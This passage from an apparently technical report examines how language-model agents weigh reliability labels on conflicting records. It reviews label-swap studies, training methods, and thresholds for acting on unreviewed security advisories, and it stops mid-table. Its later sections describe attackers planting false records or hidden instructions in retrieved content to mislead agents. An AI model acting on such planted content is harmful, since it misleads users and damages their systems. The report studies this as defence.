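Su and colleagues give two reasons for their contract. First, labels can be wrong or outdated, and an attacker may be able to change them. Second, the model's confidence and requests for evidence can still reflect uncertainty, so a fixed verdict discards no information. They recognize that other contracts are reasonable, such as one that lets a model abstain when it has only unreliable sources.

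The contract fits the question they asked, which was whether the evidence supports a claim, because that doesn't depend on who wrote the evidence. Users often want to know whether the claim is true, and the source matters for judging that. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an old document that names the previous holder of an office. The name is correct if the question is what the document reports, but not if the question is who holds the office today.

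When an agent cannot check the content of two conflicting records, the reliability of their sources may be the only evidence about which is right. In the earlier example of weighted votes, a curated source that is right 95% of the time disagreed with an import that is right 70% of the time, and the curated source had an 89% chance of being correct. If the two sources swap labels, and the new labels are accurate, the chance that the same answer is correct falls to 11%. A model that had to keep its answer would be giving one it should consider probably false. Lowering its confidence would not fix this, because it should give the other answer with 89% confidence. The contract is therefore incompatible with well-calibrated confidence in this case.

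A model that uses source labels may still give the same answer after a label changes if all the evidence supports that answer. If the only source supports "yes" and its reliability falls from 90% to 60%, "yes" is still the more likely answer, and only the model's confidence should fall. Abstaining may also be reasonable at 60%, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The TRUSTSWAP contract and a test by Zhang and colleagues differ mainly on whether a label should change the verdict. Zhang and colleagues gave models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other from a source that had been right in four of eight. With the previous section's correction for small samples, these records suggest accuracies of 80% and 50%. A model that picks the more likely answer should always choose the report from the source with the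 better record, so its answer should change when the two records are swapped.

GPT-6 Sol did exactly this, with a swap effect of 100 points. The effect was 88.3 points for Kimi-K2.6, 33.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.3 for GPT-5.4. It was 0.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, although it identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked. Under the TRUSTSWAP contract, Qwen3.8-27B's behavior would be perfect and GPT-6 Sol's would be the worst possible.

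Zhang and colleagues treat neither answer as correct, because the reports alone could not settle the dispute. When they added a trusted record that settled it, most of the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. They also found that adding a rule for weighing evidence to a prompt with an organized list of the evidence increased the swap effect by 39.2 and 47.2 points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, but not in a smaller one.

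The best argument for the stricter contract is that a wrong label can do harm. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" had given a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. In the five open-weight models, a tentative suggestion had the least effect and an attribution to a verified source had the most.

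Users may not be able to detect such errors by looking for low confidence. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions and found that a wrong endorsement misled the models more when it came from a more expert source. Wrong endorsements also made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

Because the endorsed answers in the comparison were always wrong, these experiments show how much harm a false label can do, but not whether the models relied on labels too much. If a source is right 99% of the time, a model that is 80% sure of its own answer should usually accept the source's correction. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) makes this point about its own results. It attributed wrong answers to sources described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases at the lowest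 level and 58.6% at the highest, while GPT-5.4's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%. These results don't show which model used the labels better, because a claim of 90% reliability may itself be evidence for the answer.

Accurate labels do not guarantee better answers either. Huang reviews an experiment with ASTUTE RAG, a system that can label each passage as coming from a search or from the model's own memory. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

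What a label should change therefore depends on what the agent can check and on who controls the label.

| Situation | Answer | Confidence and further searching |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has settled the question directly, for example with a successful test | Labels should not change it | Labels should have little effect |
| All the records agree, but the agent cannot check them | Labels may lead to an abstention but not a reversal | Labels should affect both |
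| Records conflict, and the agent cannot check them | Labels may reverse it | Labels should affect both |
| The submitter can write the label | The label should not change it | The label should not make the agent more confident |

This is also why a test should count reversals and abstentions separately. Su and colleagues argue that most of the trained 4B model's reversals are unjustifiable because they occurred when the swap lowered every "high" source together. This holds if all the sources had the same label. But the evidence could also include "medium" sources, and the swap would put the former "high" sources below them, so a model that weighs sources by reliability could reasonably change sides.

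Lowering the labels by one step is a cleaner test in this respect, because "high" sources become "medium" and "medium" sources become "low". It still reversed about 1.4% of the trained 4B model's confident verdicts, compared with 1.9% for the swap, so changes in the sources' ranking probably don't explain all the reversals.

### Testing the two quillparse advisories

A test for an agent should also cover its actions. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 450 tasks that required a tool call. They added a statement to each task and varied only whether a marker described the statement's source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the marker altered 5.4% of the tool choices and inputs they checked when the statement conflicted with the correct action, and 1.7% when it supported the correct action.

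In the conflicting cases, the "untrusted" marker changed 4.0% of the choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. An explicit policy on which sources could determine an action reduced the remaining errors with untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. The effect ranged from 18.1 percentage points for one model to none for another.

To run a similar test on quillparse, a developer can give the agent the tool results for QUILL-1 (the reviewed advisory) and QUILL-2 (the imported one). The agent should work in an isolated copy of a project and answer whether version 2.4.1 is "safe", "vulnerable" or "cannot confirm". In the first round, the developer should not let the agent run the attack script or read quillparse's source code. The developer should make the following changes one at a time.

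| Test | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Mark QUILL-2 as reviewed and QUILL-1 as unreviewed | More concern about 2.4.1; the answer may change to "vulnerable" |
| Remove | Delete the review status from both | "Cannot confirm" and a search for more evidence |
| Lower | Mark both as unreviewed | "Cannot confirm", less confidence and more searching |
| Repeat | Return QUILL-2 three times, with the same original source | No change |
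| Add evidence | Replace the two extra copies with reports from two other researchers who tested 2.4.1 themselves | More confidence that 2.4.1 is vulnerable |
| Reorder | Return QUILL-2 first | No change |

The swap should change only the review status. The developer should leave out the review dates and the notes on what each review covered, because a review of QUILL-2 would have to come after version 2.4.1 and so would add new evidence. A separate comparison can restore the note that QUILL-1's review did not cover 2.4.1. The agent should then rely less on QUILL-1 for a question about 2.4.1, but no less for a question about 2.3.

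Version 2.3 is also a useful control. Both advisories describe it as vulnerable, so the agent should never answer "safe", however the advisories are labelled. Abstaining would be overcautious but might be defensible if both advisories were unreviewed.

In the second round, the agent should be able to run the script. If the script reads a protected file in version 2.4.1, the agent's final answer should be "vulnerable" whatever the labels are. The labels may still affect how soon the agent runs the script. If the script fails, the agent should not treat this as proof that 2.4.1 is safe, because the script may be broken.

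For each run, the developer should record four things:

- **Answer:** whether it stayed the same, reversed, or changed to or from "cannot confirm".
- **Confidence:** a number from 0 to 100.
- **Further search:** the queries and files the agent actually opened. TRUSTSWAP recorded only whether a model asked for more evidence and never ran the search.
- **Action:** any change to the project's code or dependencies, including one that contradicts the written answer.

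Agents can give different answers to identical inputs, so the developer should also run the unchanged version several times. If 6% of answers change between identical runs and 8% change after a label swap, the labels may account for few of those changes.

One pair of advisories can reveal a fault but cannot show how common it is. If the true flip rate is about 10%, measuring it to within 4 percentage points takes about 216 pairs. The developer can build these from invented packages with known flaws, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training. The imported advisory should be right in half the pairs, because if the reviewed advisory were always right, an agent that always followed it would get a perfect score.

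## Training a model to rely on records according to their reliability

If these tests show that an agent misuses source labels, and neither clearer instructions nor better tool results fix the problem, a developer can train the model further. This requires access to the model's weights or to a provider's training service. It may also be unnecessary, since GPT-6 Sol followed the source with the better track record every time in Zhang and colleagues' test.

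### What the model should learn

Training should teach the model to rely on a record according to the measured accuracy of the record's tier, and to adjust that reliance when the meaning of the tier's label changes. If an operator finds that its "reviewed" tier is right 80% of the time rather than 95%, the model should rely on that tier less, even though the label is still "reviewed".

The earlier formula for weighing votes among many possible answers also gives an exact target for the first goal. With four possible answers and a source that is right with probability *r*, the log-odds of the answer it names should change by

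change = ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

The next table applies this to a model that gave the named answer a 10% chance beforehand.

| Source's accuracy | Change in log-odds | Chance of the named answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +3.30 | 75% |
| 70% | +1.95 | 44% |
| 25% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −1.10 | 4% |

A source that is right less than 25% of the time does worse than a random guess, so the model should become less confident in an answer when that source gives it.

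Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found that small versions of Qwen and Gemma moved substantially toward a predictor's answer even when the prompt stated that the predictor was right 25% or 0% of the time. The models moved away from an answer when given a hint that it was wrong, so they could respond to a direct rejection but did not infer one from a low accuracy figure. In another test, a suggestion from the user's dog had nearly the same effect as one from a friend.

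The target also depends on which mistakes a source tends to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives a general formula that gives less weight to an answer the source often gives by mistake. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and 80% of its errors are the same wrong answer. When it gives that answer, the answer's log-odds should rise by 1.07 instead of 1.95. An importer that often turns "through 2.4.1" into "before 2.4.1" would be such a source.

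Training has to score the agent's final answer or action, not only its description of a record's reliability, because an agent may call a record doubtful and follow it anyway. On a set of logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models which had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

### Learning from labeled examples

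An early method, credibility-aware generation, uses fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, built the examples in three steps:

1. A search program scored how well each document or sentence matched a question and labeled it high, medium or low in credibility.
2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labeled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took the labels into account.
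3. The researchers trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to produce these explanations from the questions and labeled documents.

The paper reports a training set of about 15,000 examples, but its breakdown adds up to 27,440. The 15,000 figure may exclude the 12,552 examples from PubMedQA, a medical dataset, since the rest total 14,888.

In training, "credibility" meant only relevance to the question. Age and source reliability entered the labels later, in the tests, where each factor had a level from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

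credibility = min(max(relevance − floor(age / limit), 1), source reliability)

For example, an article might be five months old, with a relevance of 3, a reliable source and an age limit of three months. Its age divided by the limit is 1.67, which rounds down to 1. This lowers its relevance to 2, so its credibility is medium.

The next table shows how often three versions of LLaMA-2-7B answered correctly when given these labels. The middle version was trained on matching data without the labels or explanations.

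| Test | No extra training | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 17.6% | 33.4% | 57.8% |
| News questions with many outdated or irrelevant documents | 48.6% | 58.9% | 82.6% |
| News quiz with 75% fake articles | 21.3% | 38.3% | 44.2% |

The quiz with fake articles is closest to the problem of unreliable records. On that quiz, the labels and explanations added only 5.9 percentage points over ordinary training, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from each.

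Accurate labels helped much more. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-document questions, the trained 7B model's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 62.6% when "high" marked exactly the documents that supported the answer. No operator could label a real database that well, so this result is an upper limit.

A model that learned from these examples might treat a "low" label as a reason to ignore a document. It makes sense to ignore an irrelevant page, but an unreviewed advisory may be the only record about the exact version the model is asked about. The database therefore needs separate labels for relevance and reliability, and the training data needs examples in which the model should use a low-tier record.

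### Learning to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to stop repetition from overriding a model's preferences among sources. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a fixed "teacher" and a "student" that they trained. The teacher saw two conflicting tables, one from each source. The student saw the same pair and also a version in which one table appeared twice. The training minimized

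loss = 0.2 × D(original) + 0.8 × D(repeated)

Each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on the original pair and is zero if they match. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a 70% chance. If the student also gives it 70% on the original pair but only 40% when the other table appears twice, the two D values are 0 and 0.184, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.184 = 0.147.

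The researchers trained the student model on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. They tested it on other entities with government and social media sources, and added a prompt about credibility. Repeating a table that had no source had shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points when the other table came from a government agency. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, which is 79.2% smaller. The trained model also kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government's table.

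Because the student copies the teacher, it keeps the teacher's preferences whether or not they match the sources' accuracy. The method could teach an agent to count three copies of the imported quillparse advisory as one report, but not how much weight to give that report. It also needs a counterpart in which reports from independent researchers increase the agent's confidence.

### Why correct answers alone are not enough

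In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Su and colleagues used a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), to train two sizes of Qwen3 as fact-checkers. The model wrote eight answers for each claim, and training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The score depended on the answer's format, verdict and cited evidence, but not on how the model used the trust labels.

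In their training set of 311 claims, every claim with a low-trust source was false, while every claim with the verdict "supports" or "not enough information" had only high-trust sources. A model could therefore get the verdict right on every claim with a "low" label by answering "refutes" without reading the evidence. The same shortcut would be possible with a database if all the imported records in the training set were fabricated reports.

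This training raised the 8B model's flip rate from 10.5% to 15.0% in the label-swap test, while its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The 8B model's flip rate rose in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, but the 4B model's changed little.

The link between low trust and false claims may not have caused this increase. If the model had learned "low means false", it should have reversed its verdict more often after a swap, but reversals became less common. The increase came entirely from changes to or from "not enough information". The 8B model also gave that answer more often overall (26% compared with 16%), perhaps because claims with that verdict made up 30% of its training examples. Su and colleagues did not train a model on examples without the link between trust and falsehood, so their experiment can't show what caused the increase. They suggest doing so as a next step.

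Rewarding only the final answer can also teach a model to ignore records. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that medical agents trained this way retrieved evidence and then guessed from memory. A coding agent could do the same with well-known packages, whose flaws it already knows, and would then be unprepared for a flaw published last week.

### Training on swapped labels

Su and colleagues developed *trust-swap augmentation* to reduce the model's reliance on labels. It adds a copy of each claim to the training set with the "high" and "low" labels swapped and the correct verdict unchanged. Supported claims then also appear with sources labeled low-trust, so the model can no longer infer the verdict from the labels alone.

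Each of the two versions has its own group of eight answers. Suppose the model is right six times out of eight with the original labels and twice with the swapped ones. If all the answers were in one group, the average score would be 0.5 and every correct answer would be 0.5 above it. With separate groups, a correct answer with the swapped labels is 0.75 above its group's average, so training reinforces correct answers more strongly where the labels misled the model.

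For the 4B model, the method lowered the flip rate by 7% to 35% in four of the six combinations of dataset and prompt. In the main combination, the rate fell from 8.9% to 7.8% with no loss of accuracy, and the model still became less confident when its sources' labels fell. The method also reduced flips when every label was replaced with "unknown", a change not in the training set.

These gains are small and do not include the most serious errors. Reversals stayed at 1.9% in the main combination. Of 29 claims whose verdicts had flipped in at least four of five ordinary training runs, 23 still flipped in all three runs with swapped labels. At 8B, the flip rate was 14.7% with the method and 15.0% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

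The researchers also tried rewarding the model directly for suitable confidence and searching. This seemed to reduce flips in single pilot runs, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the training five times with different random seeds. A developer who trains only once could easily mistake random variation for an improvement.

Trust-swap augmentation teaches a model to keep its verdict when the trust labels change. This is right when other evidence settles the question, but not when the sources' reliability is the only evidence about which record is true.

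### Rewarding the use of evidence

Another approach is to reward a model for answers that agree with the retrieved text. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, scored medical and legal answers with

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

Each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1. A separate program scores *grounding*, which is how well the evidence supports the model's reasoning. With this reward, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's heart diagnoses that were both correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%.

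The reward has no term for whether the evidence is reliable. Suppose the only record on a question is wrong. An answer that faithfully repeats it scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, while a correct answer that contradicts it scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. This does little harm if the evidence is a patient's own chart, but in a mixed database it would train an agent to repeat false imports and stale reviews.

Guo and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in a small model trained on artificial questions. They rewarded the model equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. In theory, such a reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of any answer a source suggests. If that amount is 2, the uninformative source's effect rises from 0, the correct value, to 2, and the informative source's effect rises from 1 to 3. In the experiment, the model still relied more on the informative source,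 but it also came to rely substantially on the uninformative one, which it should have ignored.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with source-aware reinforcement learning, where "source" means either the model's own memory or the retrieved text, not the reliability of a record. At each search, the model first writes down what it remembers, without seeing its earlier reasoning, then compares this with the search results. It states which source its answer came from and earns part of its reward if the answer matches that source.

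The researchers measured how often a 3B model's reasoning had no basis in the information it was given. The rate was 16.08% with an earlier training method, 6.75% with the separated sources and 4.05% with the added reward. The first drop may partly reflect the new format, because the judging model may have counted the written-down memories as given information. Earning the reward also does not prove that an answer came from the named source, since a model can answer from memory and then name a search result that happens to agree. A database version could require the agent to name the record it relied on, and the system could then remove that record and check whether the answer changes.

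In another experiment, the researchers replaced correct search results with misleading ones in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points with the earlier method and 1.9 points with SOAR. The rate of unfounded reasoning rose by 2.15 points with the earlier method and 0.33 points with SOAR. A few bad records can therefore make a model rely less on all records, particularly if nothing helps it identify the bad ones.

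SelectBench comes closer to the choice a database agent faces, because each search result mixes useful evidence with misleading statements. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, gave the agent one of three scores:

- **−1** if it made no successful search, adopted a forbidden statement or obeyed an instruction hidden in the results
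- **+1** if it avoided these errors and gave a complete, correct answer
- **0** otherwise

They also subtracted a penalty for long outputs. For an output of *n* tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, the penalty was (*n* − 768) / 256 if *n* was between 768 and 1,024, and 1 if *n* was larger. A correct answer of 896 tokens would thus score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Qwen3.5-4B's strict success rate on 325 test questions rose from 22.46% to 25.54% after training on this reward when a program assigned the scores, and to 26.46% when another language model did. Even the larger gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's nine planned comparisons (p = 0.217), and the researchers ran each version only once.

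Most failures involved correct answers. In the more successful version, 196 of the 325 outputs were correct and complete but also contained a forbidden statement. The scoring program searched the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and counted a statement as adopted unless words such as "not" or "false" appeared nearby. In some of these outputs, the model may only have been weighing the statement. A database agent often should mention a record it does not believe, for example to warn a developer that two advisories conflict. Its reward should penalize acting on a false record or presenting it as true, but not discussing it.

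### Exceptions the model rarely tries

Reviewed records are presumably right most of the time, so an agent in training would seldom earn a reward for overruling one. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a locked chest, but it sometimes fails by chance, and in a few games only a different tool works. After two failures, switching tools is the better choice.

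Reinforcement learning could make a model switch more consistently if it already switched fairly often at the right moment. When a model almost never switched, training rewarded it for using the key and made switching even rarer. The result depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include at least one successful switch. The model had a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups, an even chance with about 35, and a nine-in-ten chance with 80.

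The same calculation can be applied to a database. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training questions have a wrong reviewed record, and the model correctly overrules such a record in 5% of attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The 50 questions would produce about 17 successful groups, while 150 questions would produce about 50 groups. The figure of 35 comes from tiny models in an artificial world, so a developer should not treat it as a requirement. But it is a reason to measure how often the model already overrules wrong records before paying for a long training run.

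Repeating the puzzles also helped. With groups of 256 attempts, only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch after one pass through 400 puzzles, but all 10 did after eight passes. A developer with few good examples of reviewed records that are wrong could therefore reuse those examples.

### A proposed training set for mixed databases

None of these studies trained a model on a database that mixes reviewed and imported records. The training set described here is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

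| Ingredient | What it should teach | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct imports | An unreviewed record can be true | The shortcut available in the training set of Su and colleagues |
| Wrong curated entries, with evidence of the error | Direct evidence can overrule a review | Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that training makes rarely tried exceptions rarer |
| Stale reviewed entries, with end dates or newer versions | A review covers only what existed at the time | Ahmed and colleagues found that larger models used end dates much better than publication dates |
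| Shuffled tier names | The definition of a tier matters, not its name | Training on swapped labels also helped when Su and colleagues removed the labels |
| Known error rates | Reliance should match accuracy | Guo and colleagues found that models followed sources with a stated accuracy of 0% |
| Copies and independent reports | Only new evidence should add confidence | Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition |

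The evidence for these ingredients varies in strength. The result on copies is the most direct, although it comes from a single small model. The evidence for shuffling names is weaker because it comes from removing labels, which is a different change. For stale records, Ahmed and colleagues changed only the prompt, so their result shows what information to include, but not that training on it works. SelectBench's training set included outdated statements, but the untrained models had already handled all 100 outdated examples in a pilot test, so the benchmark adds little evidence that such training helps.

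The examples can use invented packages, as in the label-swap test. A program can generate each one by choosing the true answer first and then writing records that are right as often as their tiers are supposed to be. One example could look like this:

```
tiers: amber records are right 60% of the time
       slate records are right 90% of the time
question: Is version 3.1 of tidewell vulnerable?
record_1: amber, "Version 3.0 fixed the flaw completely."
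record_2: slate, "The flaw is still present in 3.1."
```

If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the records are independent, the chance that version 3.1 is vulnerable is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%

In another example, the developer would swap the definitions of amber and slate, and the chance would fall to 14%. Here the best answer changes with the labels, unlike in trust-swap augmentation. Other examples should include decisive evidence, such as a successful test of the attack on version 3.1, so that the developer can swap the labels without changing the correct answer.

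The model needs to see many wrong curated entries during training, but if the prompt describes a tier as 95% accurate when 30% of its records are wrong, the model will learn to distrust accurate tiers. Varying the stated rates solves this problem. If the rates are spread evenly from 55% to 95%, a quarter of the records from these tiers will be wrong, and every stated rate will still be true. After training, the prompt would give the rates the operator had measured in its own database.

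The reward should also cover confidence. In the puzzle game, the models' choices improved but their probabilities became less accurate, because the reward paid only for winning. A standard remedy is to score confidence with

score = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a confidence of 1.0 earns only 0.70. One of the unsuccessful rewards that Su and colleagues tried included a similar term without the square. That version pays 0.58 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.70 for a confidence of 1.0, so it encourages overconfidence.

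During training, the agent should be able to run tests and open source files, and the reward should depend on its final action. Otherwise it could learn to request more evidence without learning to use it. The developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and run the label-swap tests on packages, tier names and error rates that were not in the training set. If the model does well only with familiar names, it has probably memorized the tiers instead of learning to read their definitions.

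## Deciding what an agent may do on an unreviewed record

An agent that knows exactly how reliable a record is still has to decide what to do about it. The trust tier it should require depends on the action. If an imported advisory is 70% likely to be right, the agent has good reason to mention it to the developer and to try an upgrade on a test branch, but probably not to take a live service offline.

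### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the record is right, *B* the gain from acting if it is right, and *C* the loss from acting if it is wrong. Both amounts are relative to doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the agent should act when

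*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose an imported advisory has a 70% chance of being right. The agent could upgrade the package on a branch, which would waste a few test runs if the advisory is wrong, or remove a component from a live service, which would break a feature that customers use. The numbers below are in arbitrary units and only illustrate the method.

| | Upgrade on a branch | Remove a live component |
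|---|---|---|
| Gain if the record is right (*B*) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if the record is wrong (*C*) | 1 | 40 |
| Threshold | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| Expected gain at *p* = 0.7 | 6.7 | −5 |

The agent should upgrade the package but not remove the live component. It doesn't need a precise value of *p* to decide on the upgrade, because the decision is the same at 0.2 and 0.9. For the removal, a change in *p* from 0.75 to 0.85 reverses the decision, so measuring each tier's accuracy helps an operator most here.

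An agent usually has other options too, such as switching off document uploads for a day if quillparse might be vulnerable. Suppose this gains 8 if the advisory is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. Switching off uploads is then worthwhile if the probability that the advisory is right exceeds 3/11, or 0.27. At a probability of 0.7, the expected gain is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.7, which is higher than for removing the component or doing nothing.

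An action is reversible only if undoing it also undoes its effects. A developer can restore a package's old version, but installing the new one may have run code that stole a password, and restoring the old version doesn't undo the theft. An agent should therefore try upgrades in an isolated environment that contains no credentials.

### What a check is worth

When acting on a record is too risky, the agent may be able to check it first. In the removal example, a perfect check would confirm the record 70% of the time, and the agent would gain 10 units. The other 30% of the time, it would leave the component alone and lose nothing. The expected gain is 7 units, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so the check is worth up to 7 units.

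Before the upgrade, the same check raises the expected gain only from 6.7 to 7. In general, a perfect check raises the expected gain by the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*C*.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a test detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound packages. The chance that the record is right and the test confirms it is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the chance that the record is wrong and the test confirms it anyway is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the agent removes the component only after a confirmation, its expected gain is

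0.63 × 10 − 0.015 × 40 = 5.7

The imperfect test provides most of the benefit of a perfect one. If it finds nothing, the record still has about a 20% chance of being right, which is too high for the agent to report that the package is safe.

Checking also takes time, during which attackers may get in. If a day's delay reduces the gain from 10 to 6, a perfect check before the removal is worth 4.2 units instead of 7. For the upgrade, waiting would reduce the expected gain from 6.7 to 4.2, so the agent should upgrade first and check afterwards.

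### Why Dependabot ignores unreviewed advisories

Dependabot sends no alerts for unreviewed vulnerability advisories, however severe they look. GitHub says it does this to preserve the alerts' "curated level of quality" (*advisory database now includes an unreviewed advisories section*, 2021).

The threshold for sending an alert should probably not be low, even though each alert takes a developer only a few minutes. GitHub would send a false alert to every affected project that uses Dependabot, and developers who receive many of these may stop reading the true ones. Dependabot also needs a package name and a version range to match an advisory to a project, and imported records often lack both.

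An alert can also lead to an automatic change. Dependabot now waits until a release is three days old before proposing a routine update, but it opens security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The wait protects projects from malicious releases, which usually stay online only briefly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker took over a maintainer's account in September 2025 and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other popular JavaScript packages. The malicious versions stayed online for roughly two hours. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten such attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week.

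For security updates, GitHub's review of the advisory partly takes the place of this wait. An agent that upgraded immediately because of an unreviewed advisory would have neither protection, so it should wait the three days unless it can confirm the flaw first. GitHub acknowledges that the wait does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system.

Under the Dependabot rule, even a true advisory triggers no alert while it waits for review, and the wait has grown. Segal and colleagues found that maintainers' own advisories that GitHub added to its database in January 2026 had been public for a median of 0.4 days, compared with 41.4 days for those it added in September. GitHub normally adds these advisories to the database only when it reviews them. Until then, even a search that includes unreviewed records can miss them, so an agent should also check the project's own security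 page.

GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* attributes the longer waits to a surge in reports. Submissions through GitHub's private reporting channel rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub accepts that delays can leave users exposed for longer, but argues that skipping verification would be riskier because of the false alarms it would produce. That may be true for automatic alerts to many projects, but it depends on how often unreviewed advisories are wrong, which nobody has measured. The argument is weaker for an agent that can test an upgrade in isolation. Ignoring the advisory would give up an expected gain of 6.7, using the earlier numbers.

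GitHub's decision to send alerts for imported malware reports fits the same reasoning, because a quick warning about malware brings a larger gain, and GitHub's ability to correct mistakes lowers the loss from a false report. OpenSSF keeps retracted reports in a separate folder so that GitHub's importer can clear a package that turns out to be legitimate (Cyber Security News, 2026).

### Flaws that attackers are known to use

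CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy, such as an update. GitHub's curators check an advisory against sources such as the project's release history, and they don't require that anyone has exploited the flaw.

A catalogue entry is therefore strong evidence that a flaw is real and also raises the gain from acting. If *B* rises from 10 to 100 in the removal example, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 40/140, or about 0.29. The agent still has to check whether the project uses an affected version, since an attack on one version does not show that another is vulnerable.

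A missing entry is weak evidence of safety, because an entry appears only after someone notices an attack, works out which flaw it used and reports it. This matters most for a flaw published last week, such as the one in the imported quillparse advisory.

An agent should not confuse this catalogue with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), whose scores GitHub shows next to many advisories. EPSS forecasts the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Among the recent reviewed advisories that Segal and colleagues used for comparison, the median score was 0.34%, so a low score is normal for a real flaw. A high score is a reason to investigate sooner, but it does not confirm that the flaw exists.

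### Planted records

The threshold is valid only if *p* describes an ordinary record in its tier. An attacker can break this assumption by adding a false record through an automatic import, sometimes using only a public form. The attacker can choose the claim that would do the most damage if an agent believed it, so even an accurate measurement of past imports may be a poor predictor of the next one. Operators should therefore limit the harm an agent can do based on an import, whatever the tier's average accuracy.

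Many defenses look for hidden instructions in retrieved text, such as an order to ignore the user. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that these defenses miss attacks that use false information instead of instructions. For example, an agent looking for cheap flights might buy a ticket because a web page promises a 90% refund. The promise could be genuine, but the agent often cannot tell from the wording alone, so it has to look for outside evidence.

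Schlichtkrull proposes that agents do this in five steps, borrowed from automated fact-checking:

1. Choose which claims are worth checking, based on what is at stake and how uncertain they are.
2. Search for evidence that supports or refutes each claim.
3. Assess how reliable the sources are, including the source of the original claim.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

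One study tested 19 models on 60 scenarios in areas such as finance, health and charity. In each scenario, an agent found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for a user. The models included the document about 88% of the time on average. This fell to 39% when they also received a sentence refuting the document, to 15% with a warning about its source, and to 5% with both.

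These results show that models can use good counterevidence, but the agent did not have to find it. The refutations were always correct, whereas the best fact-checking systems of the time verified only 60–65% of real claims correctly. All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The source warnings worked better than the refutations for every model, which is concerning if models react just as strongly to a warning about a source that is right.

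Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested agents that had to find the evidence themselves. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not, and wrote questions about them. They dropped questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. They told each agent to be skeptical and compare sources, and let it search and read articles for up to 100 rounds.

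In the second condition, the researchers inserted one false article as the first result of the agent's first search. All the true articles remained available. Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
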